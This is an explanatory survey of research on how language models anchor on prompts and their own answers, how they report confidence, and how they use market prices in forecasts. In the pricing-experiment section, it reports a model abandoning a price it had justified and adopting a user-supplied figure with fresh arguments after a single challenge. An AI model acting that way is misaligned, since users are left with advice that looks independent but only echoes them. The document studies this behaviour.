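Telling the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For the GPT model, the instruction only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Rescaling the estimates it gave without the instruction, using tasks with known results, reduced the error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered the estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

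### Seeing one's own first answer

Giving an answer can raise a model's confidence even without new evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, gave them advice supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, then asked for a final choice. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank.

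The model's first answer stayed in the conversation in half of the trials, and the experimenters replaced it with "xx" in the other half, so that only they had a record of the model's choice. Hiding an answer this way is impossible with people, who remember what they said. The experimenters took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, adjusted to match its accuracy, and not from a figure that the model wrote.

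Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the advice was blank, final confidence was almost exactly right if the answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high if it was visible. Seeing the answer should have made no difference, because the model had worked it out from the same question.

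Three further experiments tested possible explanations:

| Experiment | Answer changed when hidden | Answer changed when visible |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| First answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| Which of two numbers is even, with the model's own answer | – | 8.8% |
| The same task, with a wrong answer put in its place | – | 74.5% |

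The model can't merely be giving more weight to text in its prompt than to facts learned in training, because the facts about the invented cities were in the prompt too. The last two rows show that the model doesn't copy its earlier answer blindly. But identifying the even number was easy, and the model may copy more when its answers are uncertain, as they were for latitudes.

Attributing the answer to another model removed the effect. An ordinary anchor should work whoever wrote it, so the effect seems to depend on the answer being the model's own. A model's own answer may therefore be a stronger anchor than the same answer from another source, at least for a choice between two options.

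The model also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it. If it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

When its answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have after contradictory advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supportive advice. In the example, a shift 2.58 times the correct size would take the confidence from 80% to about 37%, so the model would switch answers when it should have kept its original one.

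### The same answer from the model or the user

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested stated confidence more directly by giving six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message.

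The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The average gap was 15.8 points when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 18.1 when the model gave a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Llama 3.1 70B's gap was only 1.5 points with percentages. GPT-5.2's gaps were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points with the three methods, respectively.

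This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, which would have favored the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good reason to give it.

The researchers asked about each of the four options in a separate conversation. Exactly one option is correct, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, they added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. That is about 50% to 79% per option, when the average should be 25%. When the options came from the user, the totals were lower but still too high, at 135% to 243%.

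The researchers put each option in the model's turn whether or not the model would have picked it, so the model had not chosen most of these answers. The percentage question also used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the gap. The gap also appeared on mathematics problems and open questions without listed options.

Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence. It would help less with a model that is already too cautious, because much of its effect is to lower confidence in both right and wrong answers.

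### A challenge after the first recommendation

If models tend to keep their own answers, a number suggested after the answer should have less effect than one suggested before it. An experiment on prices found nearly the opposite. For *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 launch-price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The prompt described the costs, the target margin and competitors' prices. Without a suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 from Claude and $58 from GPT.

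In one version, the prompt included a suggested price before the model answered, which moved recommendations part of the way towards it, as anchors usually do. In the other, the model first gave its own price, and the user replied, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added that someone, such as an intern or the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a different one. If the model didn't adopt that price, the user repeated it in up to four more increasingly insistent messages.

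The table gives the share of recommendations that exactly matched the suggestion. Where two prices appear, the first is for Claude and the second for GPT.

| Suggested price | Claude: before answering | Claude: one challenge | Claude: up to five | GPT: before answering | GPT: one challenge | GPT: up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
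| $78 / $70 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 0% | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After one challenge, Claude usually changed a price it had just justified. In one conversation, it recommended $48 for a shirt as a competitive price for a new brand. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to exactly $160 and argued that the shirt belonged in the luxury range. Someone who read only the last reply would have taken it for independent advice.

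The effect on GPT was smaller, and counting only exact matches exaggerates it. When the prompt suggested $70 in advance, only 7.0% of GPT's recommendations were exactly $70, but 85.2% were within $2 of it. When the suggestion came afterward, in up to five challenges, about 69% were within $2.

The experiment changed the wording of the prompt as well as the timing of the suggestion. The early suggestion followed the words "Please also note", while the late one came with a question about whether the model was sure, which hints that it should reconsider. Testing a late suggestion without that question, and the question without a suggested price, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of the question.

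The experiment is also consistent with the finding that models stick to answers they can see. In the latitude experiment, the same contradictory advice changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones, so seeing an answer made models less likely to change it but did not prevent changes. Cohen and Hage-Youssef did not test hidden answers, and their models might have changed their prices even more often if the first price had been missing from the conversation. A price also has no single correct value, so a model can find reasons for a new one more easily than for a different latitude.

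### Where stated confidence comes from

When a user asks a model how sure it is, it seems to rely largely on an assessment it made just after writing the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, on factual questions with short answers and no written reasoning.

The researchers altered the model's internal state at particular tokens and measured how its stated confidence changed. Changes at the line break immediately after the answer had a large effect, which was strongest around layers 21 to 25 of about 60. Changes at the last token before the confidence rating also mattered, but in later layers. When the researchers copied the state at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying from a high-confidence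 question into a low-confidence one raised it.

At the line break, the model has no access to the request for a rating, which comes later in the text. Blocking the last token from drawing directly on the question and answer made little difference. With a short prompt, blocking it from drawing on the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases, roughly twice as often as in a control test. No single intervention removed the effect completely, so other routes probably contribute. The pattern was similar in a smaller Qwen model and partly similar in a reasoning model, where the information was spread across the written reasoning.

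The stored assessment reflects more than how probable the answer's tokens were. Measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the internal state after the answer explained 38%.

Token probabilities can be a better guide to accuracy than stated confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models without reasoning answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Later, the models saw their answers again and decided whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median AUROC difference of 0.13 for ratings in words and 0.20 for ratings in numbers,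 compared with 0.02 for token probabilities.

This could happen even if stated confidence measured only the chance of being right, as long as the model withheld every answer whose confidence fell below some cut-off. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance. On this evidence, "90% sure" reflects both the model's readiness to stand by an answer and the chance that the answer is right. This may be why the model rates its own answers higher than a user's.

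Kale trained simple predictors on the internal states of the five open models. They outperformed the models' stated confidence in all three domains, and their calibration error was 0.17 to 0.20 lower on factual and logic questions. Kale then trained a second set of predictors to reproduce the assessment made after answering from the model's state before it answered. These provided much of the benefit of waiting without requiring the model to write an answer.

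## Asking for several estimates, or on another scale

Averaging several answers from one model removes some of the random variation, but it leaves any error that all the answers share. Asking for several estimates in one reply takes less compute. Models that answer this way give fewer probabilities near 0% and 100%. However, small models respond less reliably to evidence in this format, and the format often increases the error on probability puzzles with a known answer.

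### Averaging one person's guesses

People's second guesses contain some new information. *Measuring the Crowd Within* (Vul and Pashler, 2008) showed that the average of two guesses from the same person tends to be more accurate than a single guess, although averaging guesses from two people helps much more. Steegen et al. (2014) repeated the experiment under a preregistered plan, and Jhang counts their study among those that found a gain.

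A simple model explains the difference. Suppose that on a given question a person has a steady error, which every guess repeats, and that each guess adds a fresh random error. If b is the typical size of the steady error and σ that of the fresh one, then for the average of n guesses

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

With b = 10 and σ = 5, one guess has an expected squared error of 125. Averaging two guesses from the same person lowers it to 112.5, and averaging more of that person's guesses can't lower it below 100. Averaging one guess each from two people lowers it to 62.5 if their errors are unrelated, because their steady errors then partly cancel too.

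To gain more from a second guess, a person has to make its error differ from the first one's. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) describe two ways to do this, letting time pass and deliberately contradicting oneself. They introduced the second in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009) as "dialectical bootstrapping". The person gives an estimate, considers which of its assumptions could be wrong, makes a new estimate from different assumptions, and averages the two. The blog post *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009) describes the test, in which 101 students at the University of Basel dated 40 historical events. According to the British Psychological Society (BPS), the averages were 4.1% more accurate than the first estimates, compared with 0.3% for participants who just gave two best guesses.

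The advantage of the special instruction may be an artefact of how accuracy was measured. Someone who writes the same date twice gains nothing from averaging, and people may repeat themselves more when nobody tells them to reconsider. *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a published critique, found that the difference between the groups disappears under accuracy measures unrelated to how often people repeat their first answer. This weakens the case for telling people to reconsider, but not the basic case for averaging.

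### Five candidates in one reply

Jhang illustrates the format of five weighted estimates with GPT-6.1 Sol, which judged the probability that Tomasz, the keen hiker, both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it answered 2%. In another call it gave this list:

| Estimate | Weight | Estimate × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.300 |
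| 2% | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.450 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.925 |

The weighted average is 1.925%, almost the same as the direct answer. For a coherent forecaster, the two should agree exactly. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the right figure is 1%, a 30% chance that it is 2%, and so on, the rules of probability make the weighted average the forecaster's single probability. A large gap between the two answers therefore suggests that at least one is wrong.

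The model wrote each of the five guesses in the list with the earlier ones in its context, so they are not independent. After writing 0.5%, 1% and 2%, it was likely to continue upwards. The spread of the list shows which values the model presents as plausible, but gives little information about how much its answer would vary in a new call.

If the five estimates were independent draws, their equally weighted average should vary between replies only 1/√5, or about 45%, as much as a single answer does. This can be checked because Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, put some of the same probability questions to three models twice. The table gives the average difference between the two replies, in percentage points.

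| Model | Single answer | Five estimates, if independent | Five estimates, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.6 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7.7 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Listing five estimates made two of the models slightly steadier and OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, less steady. The repeats covered only 20 of the study's scenes, but none of the three results is close to what we would expect if the five estimates were independent.

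### Fewer extreme answers and less movement

*Hearsay or Fact?*, from October 2026, is mainly about how far models change a probability when they learn something new. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest it has rained, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival weakens that conclusion. Jhang took 240 scenes from an existing dataset based on image captions. Each came with a hypothesis, a sentence that supports it and a sentence that counts against it. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 120 of the scenes, and the two small models judged all 240.

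Every judgement was a separate call, and the measure of response to evidence was

movement = (probability after the supporting sentence − probability after the opposing sentence) / 2

If a model gives 80% after one and 30% after the other, its movement is 25 points. Jhang also counted extreme answers (at most 5% or at least 95%). In each cell below, the first figure is for a single answer and the second is for the weighted average of five estimates.

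| | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme answers | 29.6% → 4.3% | 42.0% → 4.9% | 25.2% → 14.4% |
| Average movement, in points | 18.6 → 10.7 | 20.0 → 6.3 | 25.3 → 22.8 |
| Updates in the right direction | 65.8% → 65.8% | 54.6% → 58.6% | 82.5% → 87.1% |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 14.6% → 29.0% | 16.3% → 40.6% | 9.2% → 9.6% |

The five-estimate format cut extreme answers in all three models. It also cut the average movement by 43% in Qwen3-8B, 68% in OLMo-2-7B and 10% in GPT-6.1 Sol.

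Part of this is arithmetic. A model whose direct answer is 2% can list candidates at most 2 points lower but up to 98 points higher, so any wide list pulls the average towards the middle. If a model gives its direct answer a weight of 0.6 and the other values in its list average 50%, answers of 90% and 20% become 74% and 32%, and the movement falls from 35 points to 21.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the right answers. If they were 70% and 35%, the model had been overreacting and the list brought both estimates closer. If they were 95% and 10%, the list made the estimates worse. The dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability, so we can't tell from the smaller movement alone whether the list helped.

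The last two rows of the table are more informative, because averaging towards the middle should shrink every change without reversing any. In Qwen3-8B, the share of wrong-direction updates doubled while the share of right-direction updates stayed the same. Many of its single answers had not changed after a new sentence, probably because it kept choosing the same round number. Its lists changed nearly every time, but the extra changes were, on balance, all in the wrong direction. OLMo-2-7B was not much better. "Less sensitivity" is the better description for these two models, since correcting an overreaction would not produce more wrong-direction updates. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the extra changes were mostly in the right direction and the loss of movement was small, so the result can reasonably be read as a milder reaction to the same evidence.

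In Qwen3-8B, the format also lowered the model's anchoring index for supposedly random numbers, which should have no effect on its answers. This looks like a general dampening of the model's response to information, whether relevant or not. In gpt-oss-120b, movement with the evidence fell by 2.3 points while the pull of random anchors rose, the opposite of what a remedy for bias should do. The anchoring results are descriptive and come from different questions, so this comparison is only rough.

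Movement doesn't always fall. Extreme answers became less common in all 15 model set-ups that Jhang tested formally, but the change in movement ranged from −13.7 points to +0.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best result, with extreme answers falling from 24.0% to 17.5% and no reliable change in movement.

Jhang also looked at having the software take only the highest-weighted candidate. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the loss of movement from 7.9 points to 4.6. Averaging in the less likely candidates therefore caused some of the loss, but the highest-weighted candidate had also become less responsive than the model's direct answer.

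The spread of a list may still be useful when a strong model writes it. In a separate comparison, Jhang introduced the new sentence either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that". GPT-6.1 Sol's spread changed as a measure of uncertainty should. It fell 18% after a plain statement, and was 9% larger after hearsay than after the same statement presented as fact. Qwen3-8B's spread hardly changed after a plain statement and was smaller after hearsay, so anyone using the spread has to check it on the model in question.

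### Asking for weights and applying them

Asking for the weights may change which candidates the model writes, and the software may then use the weights to compute a different average. In November 2026, Jhang ran a preregistered experiment that separates these effects, testing Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B and Spark X2.6 on problems with exact answers.

Some problems were short stories that require Bayes' rule. Others came in pairs that describe the same facts in opposite terms. For example, 60% of people might belong to a group with a 55% success rate and 40% to a group with a 25% success rate, which makes the overall rate 43%. The other version would give failure rates of 45% and 75% but still ask for the chance of success. Jhang measured the error on these problems and the gap between each pair's two answers, which should be zero.

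| How the model answered | Error, Bayes stories | Error, paired problems | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Written calculation, then one number | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five candidates, no weights, plain average | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five candidates with weights, plain average | 10.56 | 2.18 | 4.11 |
| Five candidates with weights, weighted average | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

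All figures are in percentage points. The last two rows come from the same replies and differ only in the arithmetic. Applying the weights lowered the three measures by 0.05 to 0.07 points. The row for candidates without weights comes from a different prompt. Compared with that row, the weighted format raised the measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points, but this comparison changes both the prompt and the averaging. Using the plain average for both prompts isolates the effect of asking for weights, which raised the measures by 2.81, 2.10 and 3.95 points.

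So asking for weights caused the harm, and the weights themselves barely mattered. Jhang found a possible reason in a small exploratory test on the October scenes. When the prompt stopped asking for weights, the average spread of GPT-4o-mini's candidates fell from 15.2 points to 6.6. Its movement, averaged over facts and hearsay, rose from 13.2 points to 18.7, compared with 21.6 for single answers. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern. Asking for weights seems to make a model list a wider range of values, including more that don't reflect its own estimate.

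The finding that weights barely matter once the list exists holds only for this experiment. If the candidates lie close together, or are evenly spread around the main one, weighting can't change the average much. But on an earlier set of Bayes problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5's error was 0.88 points with its weights and 5.89 without them. A user who has already asked for weights should therefore apply them.

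The weighted format roughly doubled the error on the Bayes stories compared with asking for a single number. It lowered the average error on the paired problems by 5.76 points, but most of that drop came from Gemma, whose error fell by 31.5 points. Writing out the calculation worked far better than any list, but this is possible only when the prompt contains the information needed to calculate the answer.

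Asking for answers that add up can also make them less accurate. Jhang had the same models divide the probability among three options, exactly one of which was true. The average error was 8.67 points when the prompt told the models to make the total 100%, and 7.40 points when the prompt left this out and software rescaled the answers afterwards. Asking about each option in a separate call and then rescaling gave an error of 6.96 points, which was not reliably better than 7.40. How often the models favoured the right option did not reliably change.

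### Smaller response scales

A model that reads "90%" in a story may repeat it as its answer. Asking for an answer from 0 to 13 makes that harder, because the model would have to convert 90% to 11.7. In Jhang's pilot tests on four problems with irrelevant high and low anchors, the difference between GPT-4o-mini's answers shrank from 3.27 points on a scale of 100 to 0.87 on a scale of 13. In a larger exploratory round, Qwen3-8B's average error on Bayes stories was 32.9 points on the usual scale and 21.4 on the scale of 13.

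The preregistered test used 16 Bayes stories and the same four models as the experiment on weights. The figures in the stories were either percentages or counts of people.

| Scale | Answers that repeat a number from the story (percentages) | Added error (percentages) | Added error (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 31.3% | – | – |
| 0 to 13 | 0.8% | 6.83 points | 8.18 points |
| 0 to 15 | 1.6% | 6.80 points | 11.50 points |

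Literal copying almost disappeared, but the answers got worse. The drop in copying may not mean that the models relied less on the numbers in the prompt. When Jhang converted the answers back to percentages and counted those close to a figure in the story, the scale made no reliable difference. In the stories with counts, the smallest figure was 22, so a model couldn't repeat any of them on a scale that stopped at 13 or 15.

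Rounding explains only part of the extra error. One step on a scale of 13 is 7.7 percentage points. Even if a model always rounded to a whole step, the average rounding error would be about a quarter of that, or 1.9 points. Most of the remainder probably comes from the conversion, an extra calculation that the model can get wrong. This evidence favors the ordinary percentage scale for probabilities.

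### Repeated separate calls

Separate calls to a model give independent draws, unlike estimates listed in a single reply. Making repeated calls needs only the ordinary interface, but ten calls cost about ten times as much as one.

Averaging several replies helps more when the model's answers vary more. Two replies from Qwen3-8B differed by 9.6 points on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.5 points if the variation follows a bell curve. Averaging ten replies would reduce this to 2.7. For GPT-6.1 Sol, averaging ten replies would reduce the standard deviation from about 2.0 points to 0.6, which is a small gain if the model's steady error is 10 points.

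An anchor in the prompt adds to the steady error. Suppose the true value is 100, an anchor shifts the centre of the replies to 120, and the replies have a standard deviation of 20. By the formula for people's guesses, the typical error is

√(20² + 20²/n)

The typical error is 28.3 for one call and 21.0 for the average of ten, and it never falls below 20 however many calls are averaged. A single call without the anchor would have a typical error of 20, so removing the anchor reduces the error as much as averaging an unlimited number of anchored calls.

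Repetition can also create false confidence. After 100 calls, the average would have a standard error of 2, and a range of 116 to 124 around it would look precise but miss the truth by 16. Pooling the bounds of repeated intervals, as Epstein and colleagues proposed, has the same weakness because the anchor shifts the whole pool. Changing the prompt between calls, such as by having the model start from different assumptions, is closer to Herzog and Hertwig's method and might make the steady errors differ. But if every version keeps the anchor, the shift it causes may remain in all of them.

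### Reading the distribution from hidden states

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* trains a probe to predict a model's answers from its internal, or hidden, state. Once trained, the probe needs no generated answers. In the main experiments, its input was the hidden state from the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B at the final token of a series of numbers that the model had to continue. One part of the probe predicts the next number's order of magnitude, and another predicts its value on that scale. This split keeps the largest numbers from dominating the training.

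To learn the whole distribution, the probe predicts seven quantiles. In training, each predicted quantile q at level τ incurs a loss for every answer y that the model actually gave:

loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q

loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

At the 95% level, the loss is 0.95 for an answer one unit above q and 0.05 for an answer one unit below it. The average loss is lowest when 5% of the answers lie above q, which is the definition of the 95% quantile.

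On artificial series, the probe's 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's own answers. This doesn't measure how often they contained the true next value. If the model's answers are too tightly bunched, an accurate probe's intervals will be too narrow too. The probe's estimate of the mean predicted the true value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 generated answers.

Once trained, the probe took 0.034 seconds per series, including the time to compute the hidden state, while generating one answer took 1.59 seconds and generating 100 took 3.28. But training it requires 100 samples for each series, which is the sampling the method is meant to avoid. Producing one artificial dataset took up to 10 hours and training a probe up to 4. If preparation takes the full 14 hours, a user who would otherwise generate 100 answers per question needs to ask roughly 15,000 questions to recover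 the time.

Each new model also needs its own probe, and the probe has to suit the data. When the researchers trained one on real series such as airline passenger numbers, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's answers on other series from the same collections. The figure was 82.1% for collections missing from the training data, and 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series. Forecasting questions in words, where the model may reason at length before giving a number, are even less like anything in these tests.

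An anchor in the prompt would also affect the probe, because the model has already read the anchor by the time the probe is applied. A probe that perfectly predicted the anchored answers would reproduce their errors. Training the probe on true values instead could teach it to correct recurring errors, but the training prompts would need similar anchors, as with conformal recalibration.

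## Market prices and crowd forecasts in a forecasting prompt

A market price in a forecasting prompt is an anchor that carries information, so a model may be right to move its forecast towards it. In tests from 2026, adding the price to the prompt made models' forecasts much more accurate. But GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro without web search, still scored worse than they would have by copying the price. They probably gave the price too little weight.

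A prediction market trades contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so people usually read a price of 70 cents as a probability of 70%. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine volunteers' forecasts instead. Either figure summarises what many people know about the event, unlike the number on a slot machine, so its anchoring index should be above zero.

### Use and overuse

The weight that a model gives to the price can be estimated from two separate calls, one without the price and one with it:

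weight on the price = (p − f) / (m − f)

Here f is the forecast without the price, m is the market price and p is the forecast with the price. If a model forecasts 0.40 without the price and 0.64 after seeing a price of 0.70, the weight is 0.24/0.30 = 0.8.

Whether 0.8 is too much depends on how such questions turn out. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Among all blends of the two forecasts, the lowest average Brier score comes from

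best weight = average of (m − f)(y − f) / average of (m − f)²

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) derives an equivalent formula that starts from the price and adjusts it towards the model's forecast.

Suppose there are 100 past questions on which the model alone forecast 0.40 and the price was 0.70, and the event happened in 61 of them. The best forecast would have been 0.61, which is a weight of 0.21/0.30 = 0.7, so a model with a weight of 0.8 overuses the price slightly. If the event had happened 67 times, the best weight would have been 0.9, and the same model would have underused it. The cost of a wrong weight is

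extra Brier score = (weight − best weight)² × average of (m − f)²

In both cases, this is 0.1² × 0.3² = 0.0009.

The formula also implies that a model underuses the price if its forecasts lie between its own view and the price but score worse than the price. Copying the price means giving it a weight of 1, so the model's weight must be further from the best weight than 1 is. Since the model's weight is below 1, it must also be below the best weight. This assumes the model gives the price the same weight on every question. A model that copies the price on some questions and ignores it on others can score badly even if its average weight is right.

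The weight on the price can be measured today, but estimating the best weight requires many resolved questions. With a typical gap of 0.3 between forecast and price, the estimate's standard error is about 0.16 after 100 questions and 0.05 after 1,000. If the typical gap is only 0.1, the same precision requires nine times as many questions.

Random variation between calls can also make a model seem to follow the price. An experimenter can estimate the weight the model gives the price across many questions by dividing the average of (m − f)(p − f) by the average of (m − f)², which avoids huge ratios when f and m are close. But if f varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the price is typically 0.3 away, a model that ignores the price will appear to give it a weight of 0.1. Averaging f over several calls reduces this error.

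Another way to avoid it is to change the price in the prompt. If the forecast averages 0.56 when the prompt gives a price of 0.60, and 0.72 when it gives 0.80, the weight is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. This is the usual anchoring index, with two invented prices as the anchors.

### Forecasts made with the price in view

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tested GPT-5.1 on 856 "mention markets" from the exchange Kalshi. In each market, traders bet on whether someone would use a particular word in a company's next earnings call. The model received only information from at least a week before the call, such as news and the transcript of the previous quarter's call. One version of the prompt included the market price as one more fact, while another presented it as a baseline for the model to evaluate and update using the other evidence.

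| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, question only | 0.2635 |
| GPT-5.1, with news and transcript | 0.1991 |
| The same, with the price as one more fact | 0.1674 |
| The same, with the price as a baseline to update | 0.1470 |
| Market price alone | 0.1402 |

Both ways of showing the price helped, but neither made the model as accurate as the market. By the shortcut above, GPT-5.1 probably gave the price too little weight in both versions. The baseline wording may have worked simply by raising that weight. Measuring the weight under each wording would test this.

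GPT-5.1 did best when the market price was fairly close to 50%. In 70 cases, the price and the model's updated forecast were on opposite sides of 50%. The model's forecast was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 cases with a price between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the other 32. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage when prices are extreme, because it then includes only forecasts that moved far from the price. Still, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for an earlier system. When the crowd's forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7, the system's Brier score was 0.238, compared with 0.240 for the crowd.

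Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, switched the crowd signal on and off in a system that searches the web and revises its forecast after each search. The test used 200 market questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark built from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public datasets. Murphy reports the Brier index, which is higher for better forecasts:

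Brier index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

Always answering 50% scores 50. The table gives the Brier index before any statistical recalibration, with the corresponding average Brier score in brackets.

| Forecast | Without the crowd signal | With the crowd signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no search | 67.8 (0.104) | 78.4 (0.047) |
| Full system | 77.1 (0.052) | 84.8 (0.023) |
| Copying the crowd | – | 81.5 (0.034) |

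The model made the crowd's forecast worse when it adjusted it without search, but the system with search improved on it. This makes sense, because a model has little reason to depart from the price unless it has evidence that the traders lacked or misjudged. Some of the system's advantage may also come from more recent news, because ForecastBench records the crowd's forecast when it creates a question, typically about ten days before forecasts are due.

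That advantage is also uncertain. In Murphy's main comparison, the recalibrated system scored 83.8, 2.3 points more than copying the crowd, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The full system can use the crowd's forecast twice, first in the prompt and then in software that pulls the average of five runs towards that forecast when the runs disagree. The ablation therefore measures the combined effect of both uses, not just how well the model uses the forecast in its prompt.

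Prophet Arena, a live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), gives every model the same news, latest contract prices and trading volumes in each prompt. The evaluation covered 1,367 events, each with one or more yes-or-no markets. Many models were well calibrated, but their forecasts reflected new information more slowly than market prices did as an event's resolution approached. A model could have kept up by copying the latest price, so this too suggests that models underuse the prices they are given.

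Reluctance to give extreme probabilities could produce the same pattern, since prices tend to approach 0 or 1 near the end. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that language models often shift forecasts towards 50%, for example by giving 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. Suppose a model forecasts 0.80 alone and 0.90 after seeing a price of 0.98. The measured weight on the price is only 0.56, but the model may give the price full weight and still avoid forecasts above 0.90. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by including prices near 50%, where the weight will still be low if the model discounts prices but not if it only avoids extremes.

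### Blending the forecast with the price afterwards

Software can combine a model's forecast with the price after the model has answered. For a blend that gives weight w to the price,

Brier score of the blend = w × B₁ + (1 − w) × B₂ − w(1 − w) × D

B₁ and B₂ are the average Brier scores of the price and the model, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts. The last term is why a blend can beat both sources, even if one is clearly worse.

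Alur and colleagues tested this with the AIA Forecaster, in which several agents search the news independently and a supervisor agent looks into their disagreements. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a blend of the two was more accurate than either. Their regression gave the system's forecasts roughly a third of the weight.

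Kim and colleagues arrived at a similar split. They gave 70% of the weight to the price and 30% to GPT-5.1's updated forecast, which produced a Brier score of 0.1392, compared with 0.1402 for the price alone. Putting their figures into the formula gives D = 0.0145, a typical difference of 12 percentage points, and a best weight of about 0.73, so their choice was nearly optimal. However, GPT-5.1's prompt already included the price, so the price's total weight was above 0.7. For example, if the updated forecast put a weight of 0.6 on the price, the total would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

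An improvement of 0.0010 is also small enough to have other causes. A blend can beat the price even when the second source contains no information about the events. If events priced at 10% happen only 6% of the time, a blend that gives 60% weight to the price and 40% to a constant forecast of 0% comes out at 6%, which is perfectly calibrated for those events. A fair test first uses past outcomes to correct the price for such errors, then checks whether adding the model's forecast still improves it.

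Tiwari and colleagues made this correction in a test of four open models on 4,974 questions. The external forecast came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model, depending on the question. The models had no access to search or to this forecast. The best model's Brier score was 24.94% worse than the corrected external forecast's, but combining the models with the external forecast improved on the corrected version by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The models contributed more when the external forecast came from a market with few traders or a small crowd, perhaps because those forecasts reflected less of the available information.

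Tiwari and colleagues found that the models could add less to the external forecast when they were shown it first. The improvement in Brier score at the best weight fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

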